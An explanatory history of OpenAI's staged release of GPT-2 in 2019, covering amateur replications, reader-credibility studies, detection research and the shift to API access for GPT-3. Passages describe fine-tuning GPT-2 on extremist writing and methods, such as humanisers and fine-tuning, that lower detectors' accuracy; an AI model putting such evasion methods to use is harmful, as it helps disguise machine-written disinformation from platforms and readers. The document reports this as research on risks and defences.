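Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, tried to replicate GPT-2. He had taught himself machine learning in his spare time and had never worked with this kind of model. Google gave researchers free computing, and its staff usually gave Leahy more when he told them he had run short. He trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about a week on hardware that he described in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) as more powerful than OpenAI's. The project took about 200 hours of his time, mostly in April and May, and cost €600 to €800.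 He published a model slightly larger than OpenAI's second-smallest and said he would publish the full-sized one on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

In a long essay on 6 June, Leahy (2019) made his case for publishing and asked readers to prove him wrong. He thought such technology might make people better at dealing with the misinformation they already encountered online. He did not expect automatic detectors to solve the problem, because relying on one meant "only moving our trust from our own faculties to those of the machine".

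OpenAI contacted Leahy almost immediately. Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu talked with him for an hour, and he learned that OpenAI had debated the decision more than its announcement suggested, but he still wasn't convinced. According to the LessWrong post *The Hacker Learns to Trust* (2019), which quotes his essays at length, he changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. The argument that persuaded him was mostly about future AI systems rather than GPT-2. It held that someone will eventually build something truly dangerous, and that by then researchers need to be in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns. If those who delay a release are ridiculed or lose credit, the argument went, everyone will hurry. On 13 June Leahy announced that he would not publish, though he stood by most of what he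 had written a week earlier.

The same day, in *Addendum* (2019), he revealed that the copy was poor. OpenAI had helped him to measure its perplexity properly:

| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB (a standard set of English text) | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy's copy scored worse on LAMBADA than the record of 99 that GPT-2 had beaten. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but had guessed at settings that OpenAI left out of its paper. He had also let training data leak into his tests, which inflated his first results. He suspected that the copy wrote worse than even the smallest public GPT-2. He withheld it anyway, because he thought its faults were easy to fix, because someone could save computing by starting from it, and because publishing would undermine his message.

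Commenters on LessWrong called this a purely symbolic gesture, and Leahy agreed. He knew by then that the copy was weak, so his decision is not much evidence of what a student with a working copy would do. The copy's weakness does show that leaving settings out of a paper can delay a capable amateur.

### OpenGPT-2

On 22 August 2019, two days after OpenAI released its third model, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen posted a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 for anyone to download. Both had just finished master's degrees at Brown University.

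In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues described building their model from GROVER's published code, which they changed to predict plain text as GPT-2 does. They kept most of GROVER's settings. They rebuilt the training data from links on Reddit, as OpenAI had described, then removed Wikipedia, texts in other languages, near-duplicates and very short pages. They also published the dataset. Google provided the computing for free. It was worth about $50,000, half of Howard's upper estimate.

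They reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. Brundage told WIRED that their figures suggested a slightly weaker model, but that nobody had had time to test it properly. This copy came much closer to GPT-2 than Leahy's did, at least on the figures they reported.

Gokaslan and Cohen had not worked on language models before, and they wanted their copy of GPT-2 to show that OpenAI's strategy was wrong to rely on the model being hard to replicate. They also argued, as Zellers had, that such models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text. They inferred that their copy would add little danger because OpenAI had just reported that its third model wrote fake news about as well as the full one.

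The two people whose copy of GPT-2 worked had tried to consult OpenAI first. They emailed the GPT-2 paper's lead author several times and got no answer. A spokesperson told WIRED that the lead author "gets a lot of email" and that OpenAI's policy team was watching a different address. OpenAI had spent an hour with Leahy, whose copy didn't work.

GROVER's code also made their work easier. Its creators had restricted their largest model, but anyone with the code needed only data and computing power to train another, and Google was offering computing power for free.

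### What other developers did

Several companies also had to decide what to release in 2019. Solaiman and colleagues and an August post by OpenAI record their choices:

| Developer | Model | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | A chatbot based on GPT-2 | Released a demonstration and a discussion of the ethics, but not the large model |
| AI21 Labs | HAIM, a text generator | Released only a version with 345 million parameters, the size of models already public |
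| Salesforce | CTRL, a model that users can steer more precisely | Released it with an analysis of its effects on society |

Salesforce made its decision using a trial process based on work by the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and research groups that was developing publication norms with OpenAI. Nvidia trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the one OpenAI was withholding.

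OpenAI also said in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-sized model. OpenAI took this as evidence that coordination was "difficult, but possible". Two days later, Gokaslan and Cohen published their own full-sized model.

### Whether a delay was futile

A delay can be useful even when replication is certain, if defenders use the time to prepare. How long the delay lasts depends on the least cautious person able to make a copy. Nick Bostrom and two colleagues had named this problem the unilateralist's curse.

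By this measure, the delay did better than the critics expected. Someone published a model comparable to the full GPT-2 after 189 days, whereas Lipton and the New York professor had expected one or two months. They may have been right about how soon people could rebuild the model, since several groups did so without releasing their copies.

It is less clear that OpenAI's example restrained them. A company may keep a model private because it is valuable, and OpenAI said these conversations were difficult partly because they concerned proprietary systems. The best evidence of influence comes from people who explained their decisions. Zellers wrote that OpenAI's staged release had partly inspired his team to share GROVER-Mega with researchers, and Leahy described being persuaded not to release his model.

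Defenders did use some of the time. GROVER's creators published a detector three months before OpenGPT-2 appeared, and thanked OpenAI for drawing attention to the problem. Cohen disagreed, telling MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. The announcement may have persuaded people to study detection while the lack of access to the weights made that work harder.

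Better evidence would have to connect the delay to an attack that failed or never happened. One example would be a spammer who looked for the full model, couldn't get it and gave up. A jump in machine-written abuse soon after the larger models became public would suggest that withholding them had limited it. Evidence that the delay helped defenders could come from a website that changed its rules or filters during the delay and later stopped an attack because of the change.

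The nine months of staged release could not by themselves settle whether withholding GPT-2 was justified. If nobody misused the model, that could be because the delay worked or because the model was never dangerous, and nobody could rerun 2019 with an immediate release to find out. The nine months also don't show how researchers would treat a dangerous model. Gokaslan and Cohen published partly because they thought the risk was small, and they might have been more careful with a more dangerous model. But researchers would also gain more from being the first to release a more powerful one.

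Restraint also became harder to justify with each release. Zellers and colleagues, who created GROVER, later published GROVER-Mega in full, partly because other large models were already public. When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, it acknowledged in *GPT-2 1.5B release* (2019) that larger models had come out since August. The delay was therefore no longer protecting anyone, but OpenAI had kept to its schedule to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process".

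### Caution as practice

Some of OpenAI's defenders had never based their case on the delay lasting. Howard is often quoted on their side, but he was undecided about whether OpenAI should release the model, writing, "Frankly, I don't know." He valued the time the delay provided, and compared publishing without warning to a zero-day attack, in which someone exploits a software flaw before the software's makers know about it. He was "not sure" he wanted AI researchers to accept that as normal. But he also thought the most likely attacker was a foreign government that could easily spend $100,000, and that ordinary people would need the same tools to counter it.

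Zelikman thought the episode was valuable because the stakes were low, so researchers could argue about a real decision and develop expectations before they faced a harder one. Lowe wanted them to hold these discussions at a conference workshop instead of on Twitter, and to draw up a safety checklist for authors to use before releasing their work. Inside OpenAI, Cameron told Shevlane that norms had to start changing while this still seemed like "a big joke", or they would not be ready in five years. In August, Clark told MIT Technology Review that AI researchers would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that OpenAI was creating one because none existed.

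The copies of GPT-2 don't refute this argument, because a rehearsal can be useful even if the model is harmless. Peter Eckersley, who had moved from the Electronic Frontier Foundation to the Partnership on AI, called the staged release a useful experiment that showed how many details such decisions involve. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release had achieved little for GPT-2, because the work was so easy to replicate, but might set a precedent.

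If people hear that a program is too dangerous to release and nothing happens when it comes out, they may take the next warning less seriously. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted", and Lowe had noticed in the first week that prominent researchers were teaching newcomers to laugh at the whole question. Clark, who had since moved to the AI company Anthropic, later accepted part of this criticism. In a 2024 essay that Willison (2024) quotes, he wrote that it is hard to predict when a risk will arrive and how severe it will be, and that this becomes "a big problem" when people use imagined future risks to justify present policy.

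## What the nine months of staged release found

OpenAI used "staged release" to mean publishing a family of models gradually, so that people could study the models, discuss their effects and see what happened after each step. In May 2019 OpenAI also began sharing the two larger versions privately with outside researchers. Over the next six months, some of these partners tested whether people believed GPT-2's text and whether extremists could adapt the model. OpenAI worked on detecting the text and looked for signs of misuse.

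### Four releases

| Model | Released | OpenAI's main reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 124M | February 2019 | Much smaller than the full model, but enough for researchers to experiment with |
| 355M | May 2019 | Riskier than 124M but much less risky than 1.5B; many others could already train a similar model |
| 774M | August 2019 | Little sign of misuse; useful applications; lessons from partners and other developers |
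| 1.5B | November 2019 | Only slightly more convincing than 774M; no strong evidence of misuse; help for research on detection |

OpenAI based the May release mostly on judgement. It listed what it had considered, including how easily different users could get coherent text from each model, how soon others would publish something similar, and how much demand there was for harmless uses. It did not explain how much each consideration counted, and admitted that it was still uncertain about some of them. In August it was a little more specific. It planned to release the full model within a few months, but wrote that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774M model could change this plan. It did not say how much of either it would take to stop the release.

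In May OpenAI also published about 250,000 samples of text from each of the four GPT-2 models at each of two settings. Anyone could now study the withheld models' output, although they could not choose its subject or train the models further.

Meanwhile people were finding good uses for the small models. Grammarly published a paper on correcting grammar with GPT-2, a company called Deep TabNine built a tool that completes programmers' code, and others made games, poetry and a prototype that answers medical questions. Solaiman and colleagues counted this variety among their reasons for releasing the larger models. Delaying those models probably made at least some of these tools worse than they could have been.

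### Why each partnership took a separate negotiation

OpenAI gave each of its four partners GPT-2 itself, a secure interface for generating text with it, or both. Researchers at Cornell University studied whether people believe machine-written news, and the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism studied how extremists could use GPT-2. A team at the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting text from fine-tuned versions of the model, and a team at the University of Oregon developed prompts that reveal its biases.

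OpenAI later published a generic version of the contract. A partner could use the model only for purposes listed in an annex written for that partner, and could not sell it or pass it on. It had to report on its progress every four weeks and send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. The partner needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. The contract limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's.

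The annex is one reason OpenAI had to negotiate each agreement separately. A centre that trains GPT-2 on extremist writing needs different permissions from a team that surveys newspaper readers. Solaiman and colleagues concluded from the experience that there was no standard way to share a model. They did not say which terms caused the most trouble, but a university's lawyers would probably object to unlimited liability, and its researchers would probably object to letting a company approve their papers.

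The approval clause also created a conflict of interest. A partner who found GPT-2 more dangerous than OpenAI believed would have needed OpenAI's permission to publish that finding, and danger was the only ground on which OpenAI could refuse. There is no sign that OpenAI abused this power, and it printed the Middlebury team's unwelcome findings in its own report.

Solaiman and colleagues suggested that developers could vet researchers once and then give them access to several models, as some genetics databases do with their data. This would save time, but each additional partner raises the risk of a leak. If each partner had a 1 per cent chance of leaking a model, the chance of at least one leak would be about 4 per cent with four partners and 63 per cent with a hundred.

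### Whether readers believed the text

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch ran their first study in July 2019 with the 355M model, which anyone could download by then. They described it in a Foreign Affairs article that Majalla reprinted as *Not Your Father's Bots*. They had GPT-2 write 20 continuations of a New York Times story about a North Korean cargo ship that the United States had seized, and kept the three that seemed most convincing. Then 500 people each read the story's first two paragraphs, followed by either one of the three fakes or the rest of the real article.

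Eighty-three per cent of people who read the real article found it credible, compared with 72 per cent for the most credible fake and 58 per cent for the least credible. About a quarter of those who read the real article would have shared it on social media, as would a similar share of those who read the least credible fake.

These results show that many people will accept GPT-2's text, but the comparison with the New York Times is imprecise. With about 125 people in each group, the 11-point gap between the best fake and the real article has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Everyone had also just read two genuine paragraphs about a real event, so the newspaper's reporting may have made GPT-2's text more believable. Kreps and McCain argued that this resembles a real campaign, in which a person would write the false opening and use the program to generate the rest. But the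 opening in their test was true, so their test did not measure how many people would believe a false one.

The larger models did better. Hand-picked texts from the 774M and 1.5B models convinced about 75 per cent of readers, statistically similar to the share convinced by the real article. One text from the 774M model scored higher than the real article.

Choosing the best texts by hand shows what a patient propagandist could do, but not how good the average text is. In October, Kreps and McCain therefore ran a study in which nobody chose. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model from the first sentence of the same article, and a simple program removed advertisements and unfinished endings. About 200 people per model each read a different story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10:

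| Model | Readers | Mean credibility | Gain over the next smaller model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 355M | 203 | 6.07 | – |
| 774M | 199 | 6.72 | 0.65 |
| 1.5B | 207 | 6.91 | 0.19 |

The first gain was statistically significant and the second was not. Many readers could not follow the logic of their story and some suspected fake news, but none suggested that a machine had written it. Several noticed errors but explained them away because the story as a whole seemed plausible. One person, however, rejected a story from the 355M model because it mentioned two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea.

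People can also find a story credible without being persuaded by it. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) reported another experiment, in which 1,506 people read real or machine-written stories about migrants travelling towards the American border. Their party affiliation affected how credible they found a story, but reading it did little to change their views on policy. This is somewhat reassuring about a single fake article, but less relevant to a campaign that floods a forum with thousands of comments, which can do damage without changing anyone's mind about immigration. The paper disclosed that Brundage worked for OpenAI, so the company was involved in interpreting evidence about its own model.

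### A reason for caution, then a reason to release

OpenAI drew opposite lessons from the Cornell research in August and November. In its August post releasing the 774M model, it cited the figures of 72 and 83 per cent and wrote that such results made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". In November, it wrote that the small increase from 6.72 to 6.91 made it more inclined to release the full model.

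The two conclusions are compatible. The August figures concern how convincing machine-written news is, while the November figures concern how much releasing the 1.5B model would add. Considering only that addition made sense because the 774M model was already public and could not be withdrawn.

The evidence that the full model would add little was weak, however. Figures in the appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* imply that individual scores had a standard deviation of just under two points. With about 200 readers per model, the last gain of 0.19 has a margin of error of nearly 0.4. The true difference could have been anything from a slight loss to a gain of almost 0.6, close to the 0.65 gain from the previous step. Kreps and McCain expected the difference to become significant with more readers. All 900 stories also began with the same sentence about North Korea, and nobody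 measured how much better the full model was at phishing or fake reviews.

The average may be the wrong measure, because someone can generate 20 texts and post only the best one. The full model did improve at the top of the range, getting perfect marks from 19 readers, compared with 14 for the 774M model. That difference is too small to prove much, but Solaiman and colleagues also concluded that the full model's advantage lay mostly in its best output.

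A more general problem with judging each release only against the one before it is that small increases can add up. The total gain from the 355M model to the full one was 0.84 points. If OpenAI had trained ten models between them, every step would have looked negligible, and the same reasoning would have justified releasing each one. To avoid this, a developer would have to decide in advance how much total risk to accept, which OpenAI had not done. It had also released the 774M model, which accounted for the largest measured gain, eight weeks before Kreps and McCain ran the comparison.

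Releasing the full model in November still seems reasonable, mainly because a comparable copy had been public since August, which was a better argument for release than the credibility scores.

### Extremist text and bias

The Middlebury team, led by Alex Newhouse, wanted to know whether extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie fine-tuned four versions, one each for white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist ideology. They found that each version quickly picked up the vocabulary of its ideology and produced text mostly consistent with the writings it was trained on. When a program sorted the texts by topic, they fell into fairly clear groups by ideology.

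The Middlebury work was good evidence that a small group could make GPT-2 sound like a particular movement, but much weaker evidence that the result would be useful to one. Newhouse and colleagues acknowledged that ideology is hard to measure, and used vocabulary and topic as substitutes. A text can contain all the right words and still make no sense or argue for the wrong side, and one of the white supremacist model's texts attacked Christianity for several lines before returning to its usual position. The team also didn't test whether anybody found the texts persuasive. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that the work had confirmed that fine-tuning makes GPT-2 seem more human, but Newhouse and colleagues listed a survey of readers as future work.

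They also tested whether GROVER, a model that both generates and detects fake news, could detect the texts. In a small sample, it missed most of the fine-tuned models' output but almost never misclassified human writing as machine-written. Even a few detections could help investigators find a network that posts machine-written text. If GROVER flagged 2 per cent of machine-written posts and 0.1 per cent of human ones, a network would get about 20 flags for 1,000 machine-written posts, compared with about one for 1,000 human posts. An investigator could not tell which of the other posts were fake, but would have good reason to look at the network.

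OpenAI had withheld the model in February partly out of concern about biased language. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-2 tended to describe criminals as men and to associate the word "God" with Christianity. OpenAI found no significant difference in gender, racial or religious bias between the 774M and 1.5B models. Withholding only the larger model therefore did nothing about these biases, and in November OpenAI published documentation warning users about them instead.

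### Detecting GPT-2

OpenAI's first detector was a simple program that looked only at which words and pairs of words a text contained. OpenAI tested it on equal numbers of human and machine-written texts, so random guessing would be right half the time. The detector was right 88 per cent of the time when the machine-written texts came from the smallest GPT-2, but only 74 per cent when they came from the largest.

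Those figures are for text in which GPT-2 chose freely among all possible next words. When OpenAI restricted it to the 40 most likely words at each step, the detector did much better, scoring 97 per cent for the smallest model and 93 per cent for the largest. Such text is easier for software to detect because it contains too few unlikely words, as was also the case with GROVER. By contrast, Solaiman and colleagues cited another team's research showing that people had the most trouble recognising the restricted text.

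By November OpenAI had built a better detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a language model that fills in missing words and does not write text. It was about 95 per cent accurate on the full GPT-2's output. A detector trained on the largest model's text also worked well on text from the smaller ones, while one trained only on a small model's text did worse on the largest. Defenders therefore needed samples from the largest model, but OpenAI had been publishing those since May without releasing the model's weights. The RoBERTa detector also beat detectors of the same size that OpenAI had built from GPT-2. This partly contradicted the argument of GROVER's creators that a generator is the best detector of its own text, and weakened the case for publishing generators to help defenders.

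Detection had two weaknesses that mattered for the kinds of misuse OpenAI feared. Accuracy rose above 90 per cent only for texts of about 70 words or more, and many social media posts and reviews are shorter. Attackers could also make their text harder to detect by fine-tuning the model. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and tried to detect the output with the original model, accuracy fell to 76 per cent. OpenAI still published the RoBERTa detector, but acknowledged that attackers could use it too.

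### Why 95 per cent was not enough

An accuracy of 95 per cent sounds high, but in August OpenAI had estimated that a detector in real use would need 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. The reason is that most posts on an ordinary website come from people, so even a small error rate produces many false accusations. Suppose that a website receives a million posts and that 1 per cent of them, or 10,000, are machine-written. If a detector is equally accurate on both kinds of text, it produces these results:

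| Accuracy | Machine-written posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 99.9% | 9,990 | 990 | 91% |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 99 | 99% |

If one post in 100 is machine-written, a detector with 95 per cent accuracy will be wrong about five of every six posts it flags. If half the posts are machine-written, as in OpenAI's tests, 95 per cent of the same detector's flags will be correct. If only one post in 1,000 is machine-written, even a detector with 99.9 per cent accuracy will be wrong about half the posts it flags.

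OpenAI concluded that websites should combine detectors with human judgement and metadata, such as how fast an account writes, how many accounts share an internet address and who is connected to whom. Large platforms already relied on such signals to find networks of human trolls, and the signals work however well the text is written. Solaiman and colleagues found this somewhat reassuring, because it meant that better machine-written text would not by itself enable large-scale abuse. They also expected detection from words alone to fail eventually, since a perfect imitation of human writing would leave nothing to detect.

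### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Better language models have made the detectors of 2019 obsolete, but so far they have not made detection hopeless. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested an open RoBERTa detector trained on GPT-2's output against four much newer models. For news articles, it gave a machine-written passage a higher score than a human one 40 to 47 per cent of the time, which is worse than the 50 per cent expected by chance. Pangram, the best commercial detector, almost never mistook machine writing for human writing or the reverse, except on the shortest texts.

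Later tests have mostly confirmed this for text that nobody has tried to disguise. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that a newer version of Pangram caught 97 per cent of fully machine-written texts and flagged none of 9,687 human ones. One co-author works for Pangram's maker. General-purpose language models did about as well when asked who wrote a text, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged only one of the human texts.

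If no errors occur in 9,687 cases, the true error rate is very probably below about 0.03 per cent. Of the million posts in the example, Pangram would then flag 9,700 machine-written ones and at most about 300 human ones, so around 97 per cent of its flags would be correct. That is close to what OpenAI asked for in 2019, at least for texts like those in the test, which averaged about 750 words. At list prices, however, checking a million texts of that length would cost about $376,000 with Pangram, or $27,000 with one of OpenAI's models.

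Disguised text is harder to catch. The research group Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors in the versions available in June 2026. The detectors caught almost everything that language models wrote in response to a plain request. When the models first read five passages by a particular author and imitated the style, the detectors missed between 10 and 18 per cent, and about a quarter or more of the scientific passages. Programs known as humanisers rewrite machine-written text to evade detection. Jabarian and Imas found that one of them had little effect on Pangram's performance. But in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), detectors recognised fewer than 4 per cent of machine-written abstracts after such rewriting. The results probably depend on the combination of humaniser and detector version.

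The hardest cases now involve text written only partly by people. In the same study of abstracts, Pangram flagged 64 to 80 per cent of those that people had written and AI had lightly edited, while GPTZero, a competitor, flagged 38 to 49 per cent. Whether these count as errors depends on the rule a teacher or editor wants to enforce. A correct flag is also now weaker evidence of misuse. In 2019 few people had an innocent reason to post machine-written comments, but today the writer may have wanted help with English.

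### Looking for misuse

While its partners studied what GPT-2 could do, OpenAI looked for people using it to do harm. It monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns, and consulted security experts and officials in defence and intelligence. It divided attackers into three tiers, and what it could expect to see differed for each.

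The least skilled attackers talk openly, and OpenAI found some people discussing how to misuse GPT-2. A small number announced explicit plans, but they seemed to know little about machine learning, and nobody in the discussions seemed to have the skills or resources to carry out their ideas. OpenAI believed that the press coverage in February had prompted the talk. If so, the warning about misuse had attracted some of the people it was about. The talk had declined by the middle of May.

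In the middle tier, some programmers had connected GPT-2 to Reddit and the chat service Discord by August. These programs had harmless uses, but OpenAI worried because malicious groups also organised on such sites. It saw people discuss spam and phishing but found no code or instructions for either. One likely reason is that GPT-2 was still too unreliable to produce convincing messages without someone checking them. Solaiman and colleagues expected this to encourage somebody to build a public interface that would let people with no skills at all generate text in bulk, but they could not predict when.

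OpenAI considered the most capable attackers, such as groups working for a government, the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2, but it could not observe them. An intelligence agency does not ask for help on a public forum, can train its own model and may prepare for years before using it. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but not what they had learned or intended.

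The lack of evidence therefore means much more for some of these groups than for others. Suppose, using invented figures, that an observer initially sees a 30 per cent chance that a given group is misusing GPT-2. If amateurs would leave public traces 80 per cent of the time, finding none reduces that chance to about 8 per cent. If a government agency would leave traces only 2 per cent of the time, finding none reduces it only to 29.6 per cent. For the same reason, OpenAI's search gave it useful information about spammers but almost none about states.

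Timing also limits the evidence. When OpenAI released the full model, the 774M version had been public for less than three months, which left little time for someone to build a tool, use it and get caught. Still, withholding the weights could most hinder people in the first tier and part of the second, and OpenAI had reasonable grounds to think that they were not an immediate threat. In November it wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and added that it could not be aware of every threat.

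### What OpenAI recommended

Solaiman and colleagues ended their report with recommendations for AI developers. They wanted better methods for weighing the benefits of a release against its harms, because they had found both difficult to judge before publication. They also thought people from outside AI research should take part when a system would affect the wider public. OpenAI had begun working on this with the Partnership on AI in June, but the project had not yet published anything.

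They also asked developers to make it easier for outsiders to analyse risks before a release, for example by vetting researchers once for several models. They warned that private sharing could put researchers without expensive computers at too great a disadvantage, and that commercial developers would have to avoid conflicts of interest when choosing whom to trust.

Their last recommendation was that AI organisations should talk to each other about unpublished work. Companies often keep results private until a paper comes out, and OpenAI had struggled to find out whom to ask. Before announcing GPT-2, it did not know whether other laboratories would soon publish something similar. In November, after speaking to several groups that had replicated the model, it admitted that it had still been "largely unable to retrieve statuses of replication efforts", so it had to guess how soon someone else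 would publish an equivalent.

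## From staged release to access through the developer's servers, 2019–2022

In August 2019, OpenAI expected staged release, combined with private sharing, to become a foundation of responsible publication for powerful AI models. Less than a year later, it instead kept the weights of its next large language model, GPT-3, private and sold access to the model over the internet. Meanwhile, others were trying to develop rules for the whole field from the debate over GPT-2.

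### Attempts at general rules

In *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) wanted to show that researchers had more choices than publishing everything or nothing. Synthetic media are audio, video, images and text that a program has generated or altered. They did not recommend any one policy, but separated the decisions about what to release, when, and to whom. A developer can release a general idea, a trained model or a finished program. The developer can do so immediately, on a fixed date, or after an event such as somebody else publishing a copy. It can give access to everyone, to applicants it approves individually, or to anyone who has passed a safety audit.

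Ovadya and Whittlestone also described how research turns into harm. Attackers have to realise that a new technique could help them, turn it into a working tool, and find it worth using. Face2Face, a program that changes a person's expression in live video, had existed for three years without anyone making it into an easy product. Synthetic photographs of faces had been good for over a year before websites let anyone generate them without any skill. Ovadya and Whittlestone called this process an "access ratchet" because it rarely reverses. They argued that a lack of misuse so far means little unless one also knows how close the technique is to being easy to use.

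Publicity can speed up the first step. Ovadya and Whittlestone called this an attention hazard. OpenAI had probably created one, since it believed press coverage of GPT-2 had prompted the talk of misuse it found on forums. But Ovadya and Whittlestone also pointed out that technology platforms and telephone companies may not build defences until the public is worried.

Among other things, Ovadya and Whittlestone recommended regular workshops, experts whom researchers could ask to assess a risk, and a shared system for vetting people who request a model. They described the usual vetting method as error-prone Google searches. The researchers who built the fake-news generator GROVER had just vetted requests themselves.

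NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, went further and required every paper for its 2020 conference to include a broader impact statement covering both good and bad consequences for society. Under the call for papers, quoted in the forum post *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, reviewers could reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality.

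*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words, and the longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. About 10 per cent of authors effectively opted out, rising to 25 per cent in the theory category. Some wrote only "Not applicable", which the organisers allowed for very theoretical work. Authors used words for benefits more often than words for harms, as might be expected when the same reviewers decide whether to accept the paper. Ashurst and colleagues still thought that some authors had investigated the issues seriously, and that one year with little guidance was too short a trial to judge the idea. In 2021 the organisers replaced the separate statement with a checklist that asked authors whether they had discussed possible negative effects.

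The Partnership on AI, which had started its project on publication norms with OpenAI in 2019, reported in May 2021. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) contains six recommendations:

| For whom | Recommendation |
| --- | --- |
| Researchers | Report motives, likely consequences and computing used |
| Researchers | Make discussion of consequences normal |
| Research leaders | Review consequences early in a project |
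| Research leaders | Commend people who identify harms |
| Conferences and journals | Have reviewers judge how well authors discuss consequences |
| Conferences and journals | Have a separate panel decide whether a paper is too risky |

If reviewers rejected papers because of the dangers their authors described, authors would describe fewer. Partnership on AI therefore wanted reviewers to reward a thorough discussion of dangers, and wanted a separate panel with wider expertise to consider remedies such as cutting a passage, staging the release or restricting the code.

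All this was voluntary and applied mainly to papers, so a company could still post a model on its own website without a conference's permission. Some researchers the Partnership consulted thought the consequences of their work were not their concern. Irene Solaiman, first author of OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2, observed in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that there was still no common standard for responsible release and no body to set one. By then she had moved to Hugging Face, which hosts open models.

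### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019), by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, offers a way to think about whether publishing a particular result would do more harm than good, which none of these rules settles. Publishing a result can help both people who want to misuse it and people who want to stop them. Shevlane and Dafoe looked for the factors that determine which effect is larger.

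Publication gives attackers nothing if they already have the knowledge. Otherwise, how much it helps them depends on whether they would discover it themselves or learn it from each other anyway, and whether they can apply it. Defenders also have to be able to understand and use the result, but they gain little from it unless an adequate defence exists and reaches the people who need it.

Shevlane and Dafoe compared software flaws with AI research such as text generation. A criminal may well find a software flaw without help, because anyone can examine the program, and the company that wrote it can usually fix the flaw with an update. With synthetic text, the weakness lies in people and institutions. Readers take fluent writing as a sign that a person wrote it, and websites have relied on the effort writing takes to limit abuse.

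A simplified calculation with invented figures shows how the factors combine. Suppose that a result would cause 100 units of harm if every attacker had it and nobody defended against it. Without publication, attackers would still cause half of that harm, and defenders could prepare only if someone gave them the result. In the software case, a working repair reaches 90 per cent of computers. In the text case, a detector catches half the fakes and half of all websites use it, so defenders prevent 25 per cent of the harm.

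| | Software flaw | Synthetic text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm if the result stays secret | 50 | 50 |
| Harm if everyone gets it | 10 | 75 |
| Harm if only defenders get it | 5 | 37.5 |

Publishing the software flaw reduces the harm by four fifths, and publishing the text generator raises it by half. Under these assumptions, publication reduces harm whenever the share of harm that attackers would cause even without publication and the share that defenders can prevent add up to more than 100 per cent.

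Telling only the defenders works best in both cases. This is practical for a software flaw because one company can act for all its customers, but nobody can privately warn every website and reader about synthetic text. OpenAI's four research partners could study GPT-2 but could not protect the whole internet.

The case for publishing also changes over time. If attackers could cause 90 per cent of the harm on their own, secrecy would leave 90 units of harm and publication 75, so even the text generator would be worth publishing. Something like this happened in August 2019, when two graduates posted a model close to the full GPT-2, after which withholding the original could prevent little harm.

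According to Shevlane and Dafoe, AI researchers had borrowed concepts and conclusions from an older debate about software flaws, where disclosure often helps defenders more than attackers. In the GPT-2 dispute, both sides did this. OpenAI called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", and some critics assumed that openness would produce defences as it does for software. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that researchers could not assume this of AI, and advised the field to study a wider range of neighbouring sciences and then make its own policy.

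The main difficulty in using this analysis is estimating its quantities. Hugh Zhang, who had argued that publicity removes most of a deception's power, would put the defenders' share well above 25 per cent. Someone who expects readers to adapt slowly would put it lower, and in 2019 nobody had measured it.

### GPT-3 as a service

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the full GPT-2. Its technical paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), reports that it could write several paragraphs that people found hard to distinguish from human writing, and calls this "a concerning milestone". Dario Amodei, a co-author of the 2018 report, was the paper's last-named author.

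On 11 June 2020, OpenAI began offering GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API). A customer's program sends text to OpenAI's servers and gets a continuation back. The weights stay on the servers, and OpenAI has never published them. The service began as a private trial, which was free for two months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020).

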